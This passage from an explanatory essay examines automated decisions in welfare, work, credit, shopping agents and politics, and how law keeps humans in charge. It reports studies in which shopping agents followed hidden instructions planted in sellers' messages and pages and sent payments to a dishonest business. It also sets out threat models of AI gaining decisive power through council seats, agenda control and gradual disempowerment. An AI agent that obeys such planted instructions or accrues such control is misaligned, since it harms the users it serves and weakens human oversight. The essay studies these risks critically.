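Parents lost homes, jobs and marriages. Authorities took more than 2,000 children from affected families into care between 2015 and 2021, although the statistics cannot show how many would have gone into care anyway. The government resigned in January 2021. The state offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each and cancelled many of their debts. By 2025 it had recognised around 40,000 parents, many of whom waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

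Article 22 would have done little to protect these parents, because an official made the final decision and the authority could argue that the decision was not solely automated. They would have been better protected by reasons for each high score, a duty to keep repayments in proportion to the mistake, and managers who acted on their own lawyer's warning.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed people from the process almost entirely. It used a simple calculation rather than machine learning. Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, while the tax office holds annual figures. From 2016, the government's software divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the average with the fortnightly income they had reported.

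Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaged over the full year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income for the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, so the calculation makes it look as if she hid A$13,000.

Before Robodebt, an official would investigate a mismatch in a welfare recipient's income records, for instance by contacting the employer. Under Robodebt, the software sent a letter and the recipient had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If she could not do so or did not reply, her averaged income could become the basis of a debt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

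Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that using averages in this way was inconsistent with the law. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal also ruled against it in individual cases. The government did not appeal, so those rulings did not reach a court that could have settled the issue for everyone. The tribunal could cancel the debt of a claimant who won, but it had no power over the system, which kept sending the same letter to thousands of others.

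In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. It repaid roughly A$750 million, paid A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission heard from the mothers of young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, and its 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

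Robodebt partly supports Huq's preference for fixing whole systems, but individual challenges also exposed the fault and finally led a court to deal with it. The tribunal had no way to turn the government's repeated losses into an order to stop the scheme.

### Freedoms that no single decision takes away

These rules and scandals all concern decisions about identifiable people. Surveillance and filtering can threaten freedom of thought, speech, religion, association and privacy without any such decision. If a camera recognises everyone entering a mosque, some people will stop going, even if it never leads to a refusal, a fine or a letter. Article 22 does not help them because there is no decision to appeal against.

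Surveillance sometimes leads to a penalty. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, apparently identified him with facial recognition, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his one-man demonstration. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his privacy and his freedom of expression. Humans decided to arrest and fine him, so protecting him would have required a limit on searching for peaceful protesters, not just a rule requiring a human decision.

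European human rights law protects freedom of thought more strongly than freedom of speech, worship or assembly. A state may restrict the latter three for sufficiently good reasons, but it may never punish a person for what she privately believes. Software that tries to infer beliefs or emotions from a face is therefore troubling even if it is accurate, and if it is inaccurate, people may also suffer for beliefs they do not hold.

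Automated filtering of speech can harm readers as well as the people whose posts it removes. A platform's software might wrongly remove one post about a strike, which is a minor loss, but removing 50,000 could change what a whole country knows about the strike. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove or demote their posts, and it bars larger platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. These protections do not extend to readers who never saw the posts. Aggregate figures on what a filter removes would reveal more about the loss to readers than any number of individual complaints.

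### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act bans specific practices, which makes it narrower than the Pro-Human declaration's liberty clause and easier to enforce. Most of its bans, including one on manipulative systems, have applied since 2 February 2025.

| Practice | What the Act forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Rating people over time by their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting or treatment out of proportion to their conduct | Assessments for a specific lawful purpose, such as checking a claim against income records |
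| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in education | Medical and safety uses, and uses elsewhere, such as in shops or by police |
| Crime prediction | Predicting whether someone will offend solely from a profile or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime, and predictions about places |
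| Live biometric identification by police in public | Identifying people remotely in real time | Searches for certain victims and missing people, for suspects in listed serious crimes, and to prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks |

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as governments. An agency would probably break it by cutting a woman's housing benefit because her children often missed school, since the two are largely unrelated. The Act also forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and sorting people by biometric data to infer their religion, politics or sexual orientation. In 2026 lawmakers added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to InfoCom.

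Before police can use live identification, the member state must also pass a law permitting it. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in an emergency, when police have 24 hours to apply. No one may make a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely because the system matched that person's face.

Civil liberties groups wanted a complete ban, arguing mainly that the exceptions require the same equipment as mass surveillance. To find one missing child, the cameras have to scan everyone who walks past. If police scan 100,000 people to find one suspect, and the system wrongly matches only one person in a thousand, it will flag about 100 innocent people. Officers would have to treat each match as weak evidence, which is difficult when they believe they are looking for a terrorist.

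Critics have also identified gaps in the Act. Police may still run facial recognition on recordings after a protest, under weaker conditions, so a protester who expects this has almost as much reason to stay at home. The Act does not cover national security. Its ban on crime prediction depends on the word "solely", so a police force might avoid the ban by adding one relevant fact to a profile, much as an agency might add a token human to avoid Article 22.

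Some governments and police forces think the bans already go too far. A live search might find a kidnapped child in an hour, while searching a recording the next day might be too late. That is a strong reason for the exception for victims, but a weaker one for covering a long list of crimes, since police can often make an arrest later. The case against the ban on emotion recognition is weaker, because the evidence that faces reliably reveal feelings is poor. Even if the technology improved, an employee would still have good reason to object to her manager monitoring her mood.

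### A checklist for one refusal

In the example of the woman with the back injury, the agency's software might refuse her claim with a letter that reads "You do not meet the conditions for this benefit" and gives a phone number. An auditor could check the case as follows.

| Check | What the agency should be able to show | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | She knew about the refusal, the part software played in it, and how to challenge it | The letter does not mention software or a deadline for appeal |
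| Reasons | She could see which facts counted against her and what would have changed the result | The software relied on a doctor's letter from before her injury got worse, but nobody told her |
| A hearing | She could answer those facts, in writing or in person, before losing money she relied on | She could phone, but staff could not add evidence to the file |
| A human with power to change the result | The reviewer saw the whole file, had time to read it and could award the benefit | The reviewer could award it, but saw only the software's summary |
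| A remedy | A successful challenge would restore what she lost, and the agency would look for others with the same problem | She would get back payments, but the agency does not search for similar cases |

The agency's reviewer has real power, but the claimant does not know which medical letter the software used, so she cannot tell the reviewer that it is out of date. The summary does not include the letter's date either. The agency might still cite the reviewer as proof that it complies with Article 22. The agency should start by fixing the reasons it gives in the refusal letter. Once they identify the medical evidence and its date, the claimant can send a newer report, and the reviewer will have specific evidence to check.

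The agency can follow the checklist and still refuse to pay her. The newer report might confirm that she falls short of the legal test, in which case the reviewer should refuse the claim again and explain why. If the software reached the wrong result because of the old letter, the agency should pay her from the date of her claim. It should also search its files for other claimants whose medical evidence was out of date and reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain.

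## Decisions about work, credit and spending

A benefits agency has to apply a statute when it refuses a claim. A delivery company that drops a courier mostly applies a contract it wrote, and a lender can turn down almost anyone it expects not to repay. People therefore have fewer protections against companies than against the state, although losing a job or being refused a loan can hurt as much as being refused a benefit.

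The right limit on delegation depends on what someone stands to lose. A human should decide whether to take away a person's livelihood, while software can assign and schedule most work. Lenders can let software approve applications, but people should set the standards and reconsider refusals when an applicant asks. Shoppers can delegate any purchase where a mistake would do little harm, as long as the agent acts in their interest.

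### Suspending a courier's account

In October 2022 a car hit and killed Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old courier making a delivery in Florence. Within about a day, the delivery company Glovo sent him an automatic message saying it had closed his account for breaking its terms.

Article 10 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision of "equivalent detriment". The rule covers self-employed couriers as well as employees. A platform's software may still recommend a suspension.

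Under the directive, platforms may also automate how they assign and price individual deliveries. A large platform has to match thousands of orders with couriers in seconds, and a bad match costs someone a few euros. A suspension, however, costs a courier her whole income, and it can nearly always wait until a human has read the file.

Platforms must employ enough people with the training and authority to oversee and override these systems, and may not punish them for overriding a decision. Overseers need this protection because repeatedly reinstating couriers may annoy their employer. Platforms must also tell workers the main factors their systems use and the weight of each. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and must get written reasons for a suspension. Some data is off limits, including private conversations, emotional state and anything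 collected while the worker is off duty.

The rule has a gap, because a platform could get rid of a courier without suspending her if its software stopped offering her the better-paid deliveries until she quit. She could argue that this was a decision of equivalent detriment, but she would need to know how many offers other couriers were getting, and courts have not yet settled how large a drop would count.

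Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. As of late November, eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

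The delay matters to individual workers because a directive does not by itself bind private companies. A courier in Berlin cannot yet sue a platform for breaking Article 10, though she can rely on the GDPR. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 over a different directive. Adopting the rules may not help every worker. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warned that Czechia might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour protections in other sectors.

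### California's law on dismissal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

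The dismissed employee must receive a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. The notice must include a way to contact a human about the decision. On request, the employee can get a description of her own data that the system used.

The weak point is the word "corroborate". The statute accepts either separate evidence or the data that produced the output, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reported that the evidence must be separate. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software reads an employee's timecards and flags her as chronically absent, but her personnel file shows that she was on protected leave. A reviewer who opened the file would have to discard the flag, while one who looked only at the timecards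 would see the same absences and might confirm it. In June the bill still required an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). That requirement would have made it harder to defend a review of the timecards alone.

The California law does not cover independent contractors or require human review of hiring, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Most of California's ride-hailing and delivery drivers are contractors, so the law does not protect many of the people the European directive was written to protect. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement that expressly covers pay and conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management. The law also exempts systems that employers need to meet certain federal requirements on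 aircraft development, defence or space.

Unions wanted the bill because they think employers already let software make these decisions. The coalition behind it cited a 2025 survey by Resume Builder, a CV-writing site, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions such as pay rises and dismissals. Of those, 20%, or about 12% of all the managers surveyed, let it make final decisions with no human input. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill would raise costs, expose small employers to lawsuits over any misstep and discourage tools that might reduce bias.

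The most specific objection came from the Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday. California's privacy agency already has rules on automated employment decisions that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules apply only when software replaces human decision-making, and the agency rejected a broader version. The alliance objected that the new law would reopen that choice before anyone had seen how the rules worked, and that the law did not define when reliance becomes "primary".

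Employers have reason to want a definition, since one dismissal may now have to satisfy several tests. But the privacy rules do not cover an employee whose manager reads a damning productivity score, looks briefly at other information and fires her. The new law helps her because she would at least learn that the score was the main reason. It also helps her by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains that the law creates no separate right for employees to sue, so she cannot easily bring the case herself. Enforcement falls mainly to the state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors.

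### How a credit score becomes a decision

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to repay. A lender turns it into a decision by choosing a cut-off. Suppose a lender offers €5,000 for a year at 12% interest and pays 3% to borrow the money itself. It earns about €450 if the customer repays, but loses, say, €3,000 if she defaults. Lending is worthwhile if her chance of default is below 450 ÷ 3,450, or about 13%.

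The lender would therefore refuse a woman with a 15% chance of default. If it charged 15% interest, it would earn €600 on a good loan, the cut-off would rise to about 17%, and she would get the money. The decision would change because people at the lender chose a different interest rate, even though the model's prediction stayed the same.

Insurers more often use a score to set a price. A driver whose predicted claims cost €900 a year may get a quote of €1,200 and go without a car, although no one refused to insure her. This makes insurance decisions harder to challenge, because applicants may not realise that the insurer made one. Health insurers also decide which treatments to pay for. Since 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary.

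Applicants' rights vary by country. In the US, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific main reasons, and cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender used a credit report, she can get a free copy and dispute any errors, but she has no general right to a human decision. In the EU, Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling protect many applicants. Under a revised Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, an applicant can ask for a human explanation, give her side and have the decision reviewed whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing. These rights are broader than those in Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing, because they apply even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

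### Whether automation makes lending fairer

Supporters of automated lending argue that it reaches people whom banks overlook. Software can use rent payments or employment history to assess someone who has never had a loan, and it makes small loans worth processing. In 2019 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published figures supplied by the online lender Upstart, which had an interest in favorable results. According to these figures, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16% lower.

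Better evidence comes from *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024), which studied the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic program under which private lenders made government-guaranteed loans to small businesses. In the 2021 version of the paper, Black-owned businesses were 12.1 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar businesses to get their loan from an online financial technology firm, where processing was largely automated. When small banks automated their own processing, they lent more to Black-owned businesses, especially in places with more racial animus. The researchers conclude that automation helped partly by removing biased people from the process.

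In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price and colleagues took real mortgage applications, changed only the applicant's stated race and credit score, and asked language models whether to approve them. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. In the main test, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. Telling the model to avoid bias removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

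These results are compatible because the two studies tested different things. The government guaranteed the pandemic loans, so lenders had little need to predict who would repay, and automation mostly meant processing forms without a banker. The mortgage study tested judgement about risk, but it used general-purpose models and gave them each applicant's race, which American lenders are not allowed to consider. A lender's own model could still infer race from a postcode.

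Removing a biased loan officer can help, but a lender has to test what replaces her. It can run the mortgage experiment on its own system before launch, since the fix took only one sentence of instructions. Software can then approve loans alone, because an applicant who gets what she asked for rarely needs human review, though someone should still check that she can afford the repayments. When an application is refused, however, the lender should let the applicant correct the facts and ask for human review. It should also count how often reviewers turn good decisions into bad ones, which was Huq's worry.

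### Whom a purchasing agent serves

The company that runs a shopper's purchasing agent could earn a commission from sellers, own a shop or sell advertising. The shopper may still assume that the agent serves her interests, whereas a lender and its customer know that their interests differ. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid it a fee on each sale. The company said that product results were unsponsored and that it did not favour items sold this way. But when several merchants sold the same product, one factor in ranking them was whether they had enabled OpenAI's checkout.

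Sellers can also influence an agent directly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop, randomly varied the products' position, price, ratings and labels, and had AI agents choose among them. The agents' choices depended strongly on where a product appeared on the page, and the favoured position differed between models. Agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to prefer those the platform endorsed. Small changes to a product description, written to appeal to the agents, could greatly increase the product's share of sales. Updating the model could also change which products sold best, even when shoppers' tastes stayed the same.

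Microsoft researchers found a different bias in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses such as restaurants. Every model they tested tended to accept the first offer it received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. Some models also sent all their payments to a dishonest business that had hidden instructions in its messages. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact biases may have changed. Shoppers have no simple way to check.

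The law already imposes a duty of loyalty on human agents. Someone who buys a house for a client, for example, may not take secret payments from the seller or work for both sides without the client's consent. Software cannot owe anyone a duty, so the duty would have to fall on the company that runs the software agent. That company would have to rank products by the user's interests, disclose any payment from sellers and get the user's consent to it, and keep the user's information from being used against them. For example, an agent with a budget of €200 should not reveal that figure to a seller, who could then raise the price to match.

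Companies might object that commissions keep agents free for poorer shoppers, who might not be able to afford them otherwise. That is a fair reason to allow commissions, but not to let them affect the ranking. An auditor could check whether they do by giving the agent the same products at the same prices, changing only the commission, and seeing whether its choice changed. A loyal agent would still need to be competent, because the user of the agent that accepted the first offer overpaid even though the agent was not being paid to favor the seller.

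### A shopping mandate

Suppose the woman with the back injury lets an agent buy household goods because carrying them hurts. She records what she has authorised in a mandate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed mandates that shops and payment companies can check. Her mandate lets the agent spend up to €200 a month, only on cleaning products, bedding and kitchen equipment. The agent must ask her before placing any order above €50, and must use shops that give a full refund if she cancels within 14 days.

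| Error | Cap of €200 a month | Permitted goods | Confirmation above €50 | 14 days to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 40 bottles of detergent instead of 4, for €240 | Catches | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Buys a €45 gift card after reading a hidden instruction on a seller's page | Misses | Catches | Misses | Misses if someone has spent it |
| Buys a €120 mattress cover in the wrong size | Misses | Misses | Catches if the message gives the size | Catches if she unpacks it in time |
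| Buys five unwanted pans in separate €45 orders | Stops only the fifth | Misses | Misses | Catches if she notices in time |
| Pays €38 for a kettle that costs €29 elsewhere | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches only if she compares prices |

The cap and the list work only if something other than the agent enforces them, since an agent that can be tricked into buying a gift card can also be tricked into calling it bedding. A card company can easily enforce the cap, but it often can't enforce the list unless the shop sends it the contents of the basket, because it normally sees only the shop's name. The confirmation threshold needs to apply to the total of recent orders as well as to each order, or the agent can avoid it, even by accident, by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

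None of the limits deals well with the kettle. If the threshold were lowered to €25, she would have to approve the purchase, but the approval message might not include the cheaper kettle, and after 30 such messages she might approve everything. A disloyal provider could exploit this by steering her towards products that cost her an extra €10 a month. She would lose €120 a year even if every purchase stayed within the limits, and a million users like her would lose €120 million. Mandates are good at preventing large, obvious mistakes, but preventing small losses that always benefit the same company requires a duty of loyalty and someone to audit compliance with it.

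### The pressure on firms to delegate

A firm may want to keep a human in charge but feel that it can't afford to. Suppose two delivery platforms each consider suspending 10,000 couriers a year, and a proper review costs €20, so each spends €200,000 a year on reviews. If one drops the reviews, it can cut its prices and take customers from the other, which then has a reason to drop them too. Both end up with about the same market share as before, and couriers lose their protection. If enough firms do this, people could lose influence over much of the economy, although no firm intended it.

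The usual reply is that a common rule would make competing platforms all pay for human reviews, so none could undercut the others by skipping them. The EU's directive on platform work tries to do this by covering all such work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. For now, member states have adopted it unevenly, so a platform in Germany can avoid costs that one in Italy has to bear.

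A rule also needs a penalty large enough to deter employers from breaking it. California's penalty is $500 for each violation. If reviewing a dismissal takes an hour of a manager's time, worth $40, an employer that skips the review saves money on average unless the chance of a penalty is at least 8%. Punitive damages and legal fees could make violations much more expensive, but only if officials bring cases.

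Competition does not always favour delegation. A platform that wrongly suspends good couriers has to recruit new ones, so some firms would pay for reviews even if no law required them. Adoption also varies a lot between rich countries that compete with each other. In an OECD survey reported in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Many of those tools may do nothing more serious than plan shifts, but the gap suggests that firms have some choice about using them. Common rules also have drawbacks, since a badly designed one imposes the same mistake on everybody, and a small employer has fewer staff to handle the paperwork.

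Purchasing agents could create the same pressure for sellers. If agents accept the first offer they receive, a plumber who reads each request before quoting will lose work to one whose software replies instantly, even if her quotes are better. She would have to let software set her prices to stay in business. A marketplace could prevent this by holding all offers for an hour and then showing them to the buyer's agent in random order. The plumber could keep reading requests herself, and a customer with a burst pipe could choose to skip the wait.

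## Political and community decisions

Neighbours can each choose their own plumber, but a town that has to close one of its two primary schools must make a single choice for everybody, including the parents who wanted the other school closed.

Suppose software predicts exam results more accurately than any official, and it predicts that pupils will do better if the town closes the smaller school. Parents could accept the prediction and still object, because the smaller school is the only one their children can walk to. Their objection is about the goal, and the town cannot use a better prediction of exam results to decide how much those results matter.

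Even parents who share the goal have to live with a decision that goes against them, so they have reason to care who makes it. Legitimacy is the right to decide for a group, and an elected council can have that right and still choose badly. Consent is harder to establish because hardly anyone has personally agreed to be governed by a town council, but residents can agree, through a vote or their representatives, to let software settle certain questions. They also need the power to withdraw that agreement. As in a housing office, this depends on keeping staff who can still do the work.

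Democracies already hand important decisions to unelected experts. Central banks set interest rates, for example, and few people think this ends self-government. Parliament still usually sets the bank's goal, questions its governor and can change the law. Software could have a similarly limited role if citizens kept similar powers over it.

### The RAND model

A promise that people will keep these powers is hard to check. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research institute, propose a way to measure whether people have kept them. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

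The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle the group's choice. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

They also describe three ways AI can reduce human agency. Human disenfranchisement means fewer people take part in the decision. AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain decision-making power, so that some decisive coalitions include them. Agenda control means AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

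Formally, the erosion ends when one minimal coalition can determine the outcome of every choice. If that coalition consisted of AI systems, people could regain power only if the systems gave it back. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux adds that people might no longer have the skills to decide, and that removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated.

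### A council of five

In a council of five that decides by majority vote, any three or more members can pass a motion, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. Only the ten coalitions of three are minimal, because a larger one can lose a member and still win.

Now suppose the council gives some of its seats to AI systems.

| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
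| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In a five-member council that needs three votes to pass a motion, there are ten different groups of three members who can pass one. If an AI system takes one seat, only four of those groups are all human, although the AI has just a fifth of the votes. With two AI seats, the three remaining humans can still pass a motion by themselves, but only if they all agree. With three AI seats, the humans cannot pass anything alone, and the AI systems can pass any motion they all vote for.

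The minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so a monitor who tracked only size would notice no change. Size is more useful for detecting disenfranchisement. If the council removed two human seats and added no AI, every coalition would still be all human, but two people could decide for the town instead of three.

### An agenda set by software

Software can also decide the outcome when humans hold all five seats. Suppose the council has 40 proposals for using a piece of land, and software picks three for the councillors to consider. A library might have beaten each of the three in a vote, but if the software left it out, the councillors will never vote on it and may never hear of it.

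Software can determine the winner even when it leaves no option off the shortlist. Suppose five councillors are choosing between a school, a clinic and a park. Two prefer the school, then the clinic, then the park. Two prefer the clinic, then the park, then the school. The fifth prefers the park, then the school, then the clinic.

In head-to-head votes, the school beats the clinic by 3 to 2, the clinic beats the park by 4 to 1, and the park beats the school by 3 to 2. No option beats both of the others, so the order of the votes determines the winner.

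| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| School or clinic | School | School or park | Park |
| Clinic or park | Clinic | Clinic or school | School |
| Park or school | Park | Park or clinic | Clinic |

If the councillors vote sincerely, software that sets the voting order can produce any of the three results. A human majority would back each result, and a count of who holds the seats would still show ten all-human coalitions. The council can protect itself by letting any member add an option or change the order, and by publishing the full list of proposals. Human clerks and chairs can also manipulate agendas, but manipulation by software is harder to notice if the councillors think of its shortlist as clerical work.

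### What the coalition count leaves out

Counting coalitions does not show whether a decision was good, or whether the people in a coalition represent anyone else. Five human councillors who seized power in a coup would still get a perfect score for human composition.

It also treats all AI seats alike, although they could differ greatly. An AI system that voted exactly as residents instructed might give them more power than a councillor who ignored them. Three systems from competing developers might often disagree, while three copies of one model would probably vote together, so one company's update could change the town's policy. A human who always follows an AI's recommendations still counts as a human, even though she contributes nothing to the result.

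The end state, in which every choice has a single minimal decisive coalition, is alarming only when that coalition is small or contains no humans. A council of five humans who must all agree also meets this condition, because the full council is its only decisive coalition. That council may be slow, but AI has not disempowered it. Anyone using the condition therefore has to check the coalition's size and composition too.

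As well as counting seats, Moon and Boudreaux recommend evaluations that would detect AI influence over outcomes and over the options people see. They also want minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as the military and critical infrastructure, and checks on whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if it had to. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task a system handles. He and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" for this purpose. The audits would be worth trying on a real council, because the formal model shows what could go wrong but not how often.

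### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control of society even if no AI system ever tried to take it from them, a process they called gradual disempowerment.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
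2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in more of these roles. Competition pushes firms and states to use it, much as it could push delivery platforms to drop human reviews.
3. As institutions need people less, people have less power to influence them. Workers cannot usefully strike if nobody needs their work, and soldiers cannot refuse an order to fire on a crowd if machines receive it.
4. The losses reinforce each other. Firms that depend mostly on AI can use their wealth to influence laws and the media, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those firms has less reason to listen to voters.
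5. Eventually people have too little influence, money or understanding to reverse the process. They might still vote, but the vote would no longer determine very much.

Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be global and permanent, and could lead to human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to flourish.

AI assistants that understood people's interests and served them faithfully could help people avoid this, but serving individuals is not the same as serving the public. If everyone had such an assistant, it could warn them about what was happening and help them organise with others. This would matter because poor coordination is one reason people accept results that almost nobody wants. But a system loyal to a firm's owners might help them replace workers and lobby against taxes, and a worker's own assistant might correctly advise her that she can't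 stop them alone.

Others doubt that influence depends so much on being needed. Most retired people do not work or fight, yet they have great political influence in many democracies because they vote. Norway's government gets a lot of money from oil and still answers to its citizens. Defenders of the idea reply that pensioners live among relatives and neighbours whose work the state does need, and that Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil. Many states that became rich from oil before they had strong democratic institutions are still autocracies. That comparison suggests institutions can survive the third step if they are strong enough beforehand, which makes the outcome less certain and early action more valuable.

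The argument also depends on several uncertain claims all being true. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 33%. That would still be a very large risk when the loss is permanent, but the 80% is only an illustration, and nobody has good data for the real figures. The last step seems the most doubtful, because people have recovered from severe losses of power before, although never when their labour had lost its value.

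Trends in democracy cannot settle the question. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* cites figures showing that 2.3 billion people lived in democracies in 2024, down from 3.9 billion in 2016. Most of that decline occurred because the researchers who compile the data stopped counting India as a democracy, and the decline began before today's AI systems existed. It would be better to test the mechanism directly, for example by checking whether governments become less responsive to a group of workers after AI replaces them.

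### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become a minister in charge of public procurement, the buying of goods and services for the state. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Earlier political avatars had mostly proposed policies or tracked what voters wanted. Diella was different, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, because it was likely to help decide which companies won public contracts.

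There is no public evidence that Diella, Albania's AI minister, has decided any tenders. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that after a year its role in tenders was still unclear, and that the head of the procurement agency described it as still in development. Prime Minister Edi Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

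The government's plan is also more modest than the title of minister suggests. In a speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that most of the procurement workflow would no longer involve people, but that a human commission would make the final decision "based on all the information provided by Diella". He also promised that anyone could check the process by hand. The commission would keep formal authority, but if it saw only the bids and facts that the software selected, the software could greatly influence what it considered. A company that lost a contract would need to know whether the commission had read its bid.

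The people who build a machine can take bribes even though the machine cannot. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors are investigating the state agency that developed Diella and accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and as of August 2026 none of the accused had been indicted. Even so, an agency that can change the software could help a favoured company without bribing anyone on the commission. To detect this, outsiders would need access to the software's settings, a log of every change to them, and the files on each tender.

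Parliament had little chance to discuss any of this. According to Fortune (2025), the session on the new government's programme ended after 25 minutes as opposition members banged on their tables, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament while the opposition boycotted the vote. The avatar's speech to parliament included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", according to the German broadcaster DW.

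On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a request by 39 opposition members to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella. In its full reasoning, published in November, the court described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). In the court's view, the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet.

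The court added that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace powers that the constitution and the law give to public bodies. Whoever holds a power remains responsible for what AI does in exercising it. The use of AI also needs a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data.

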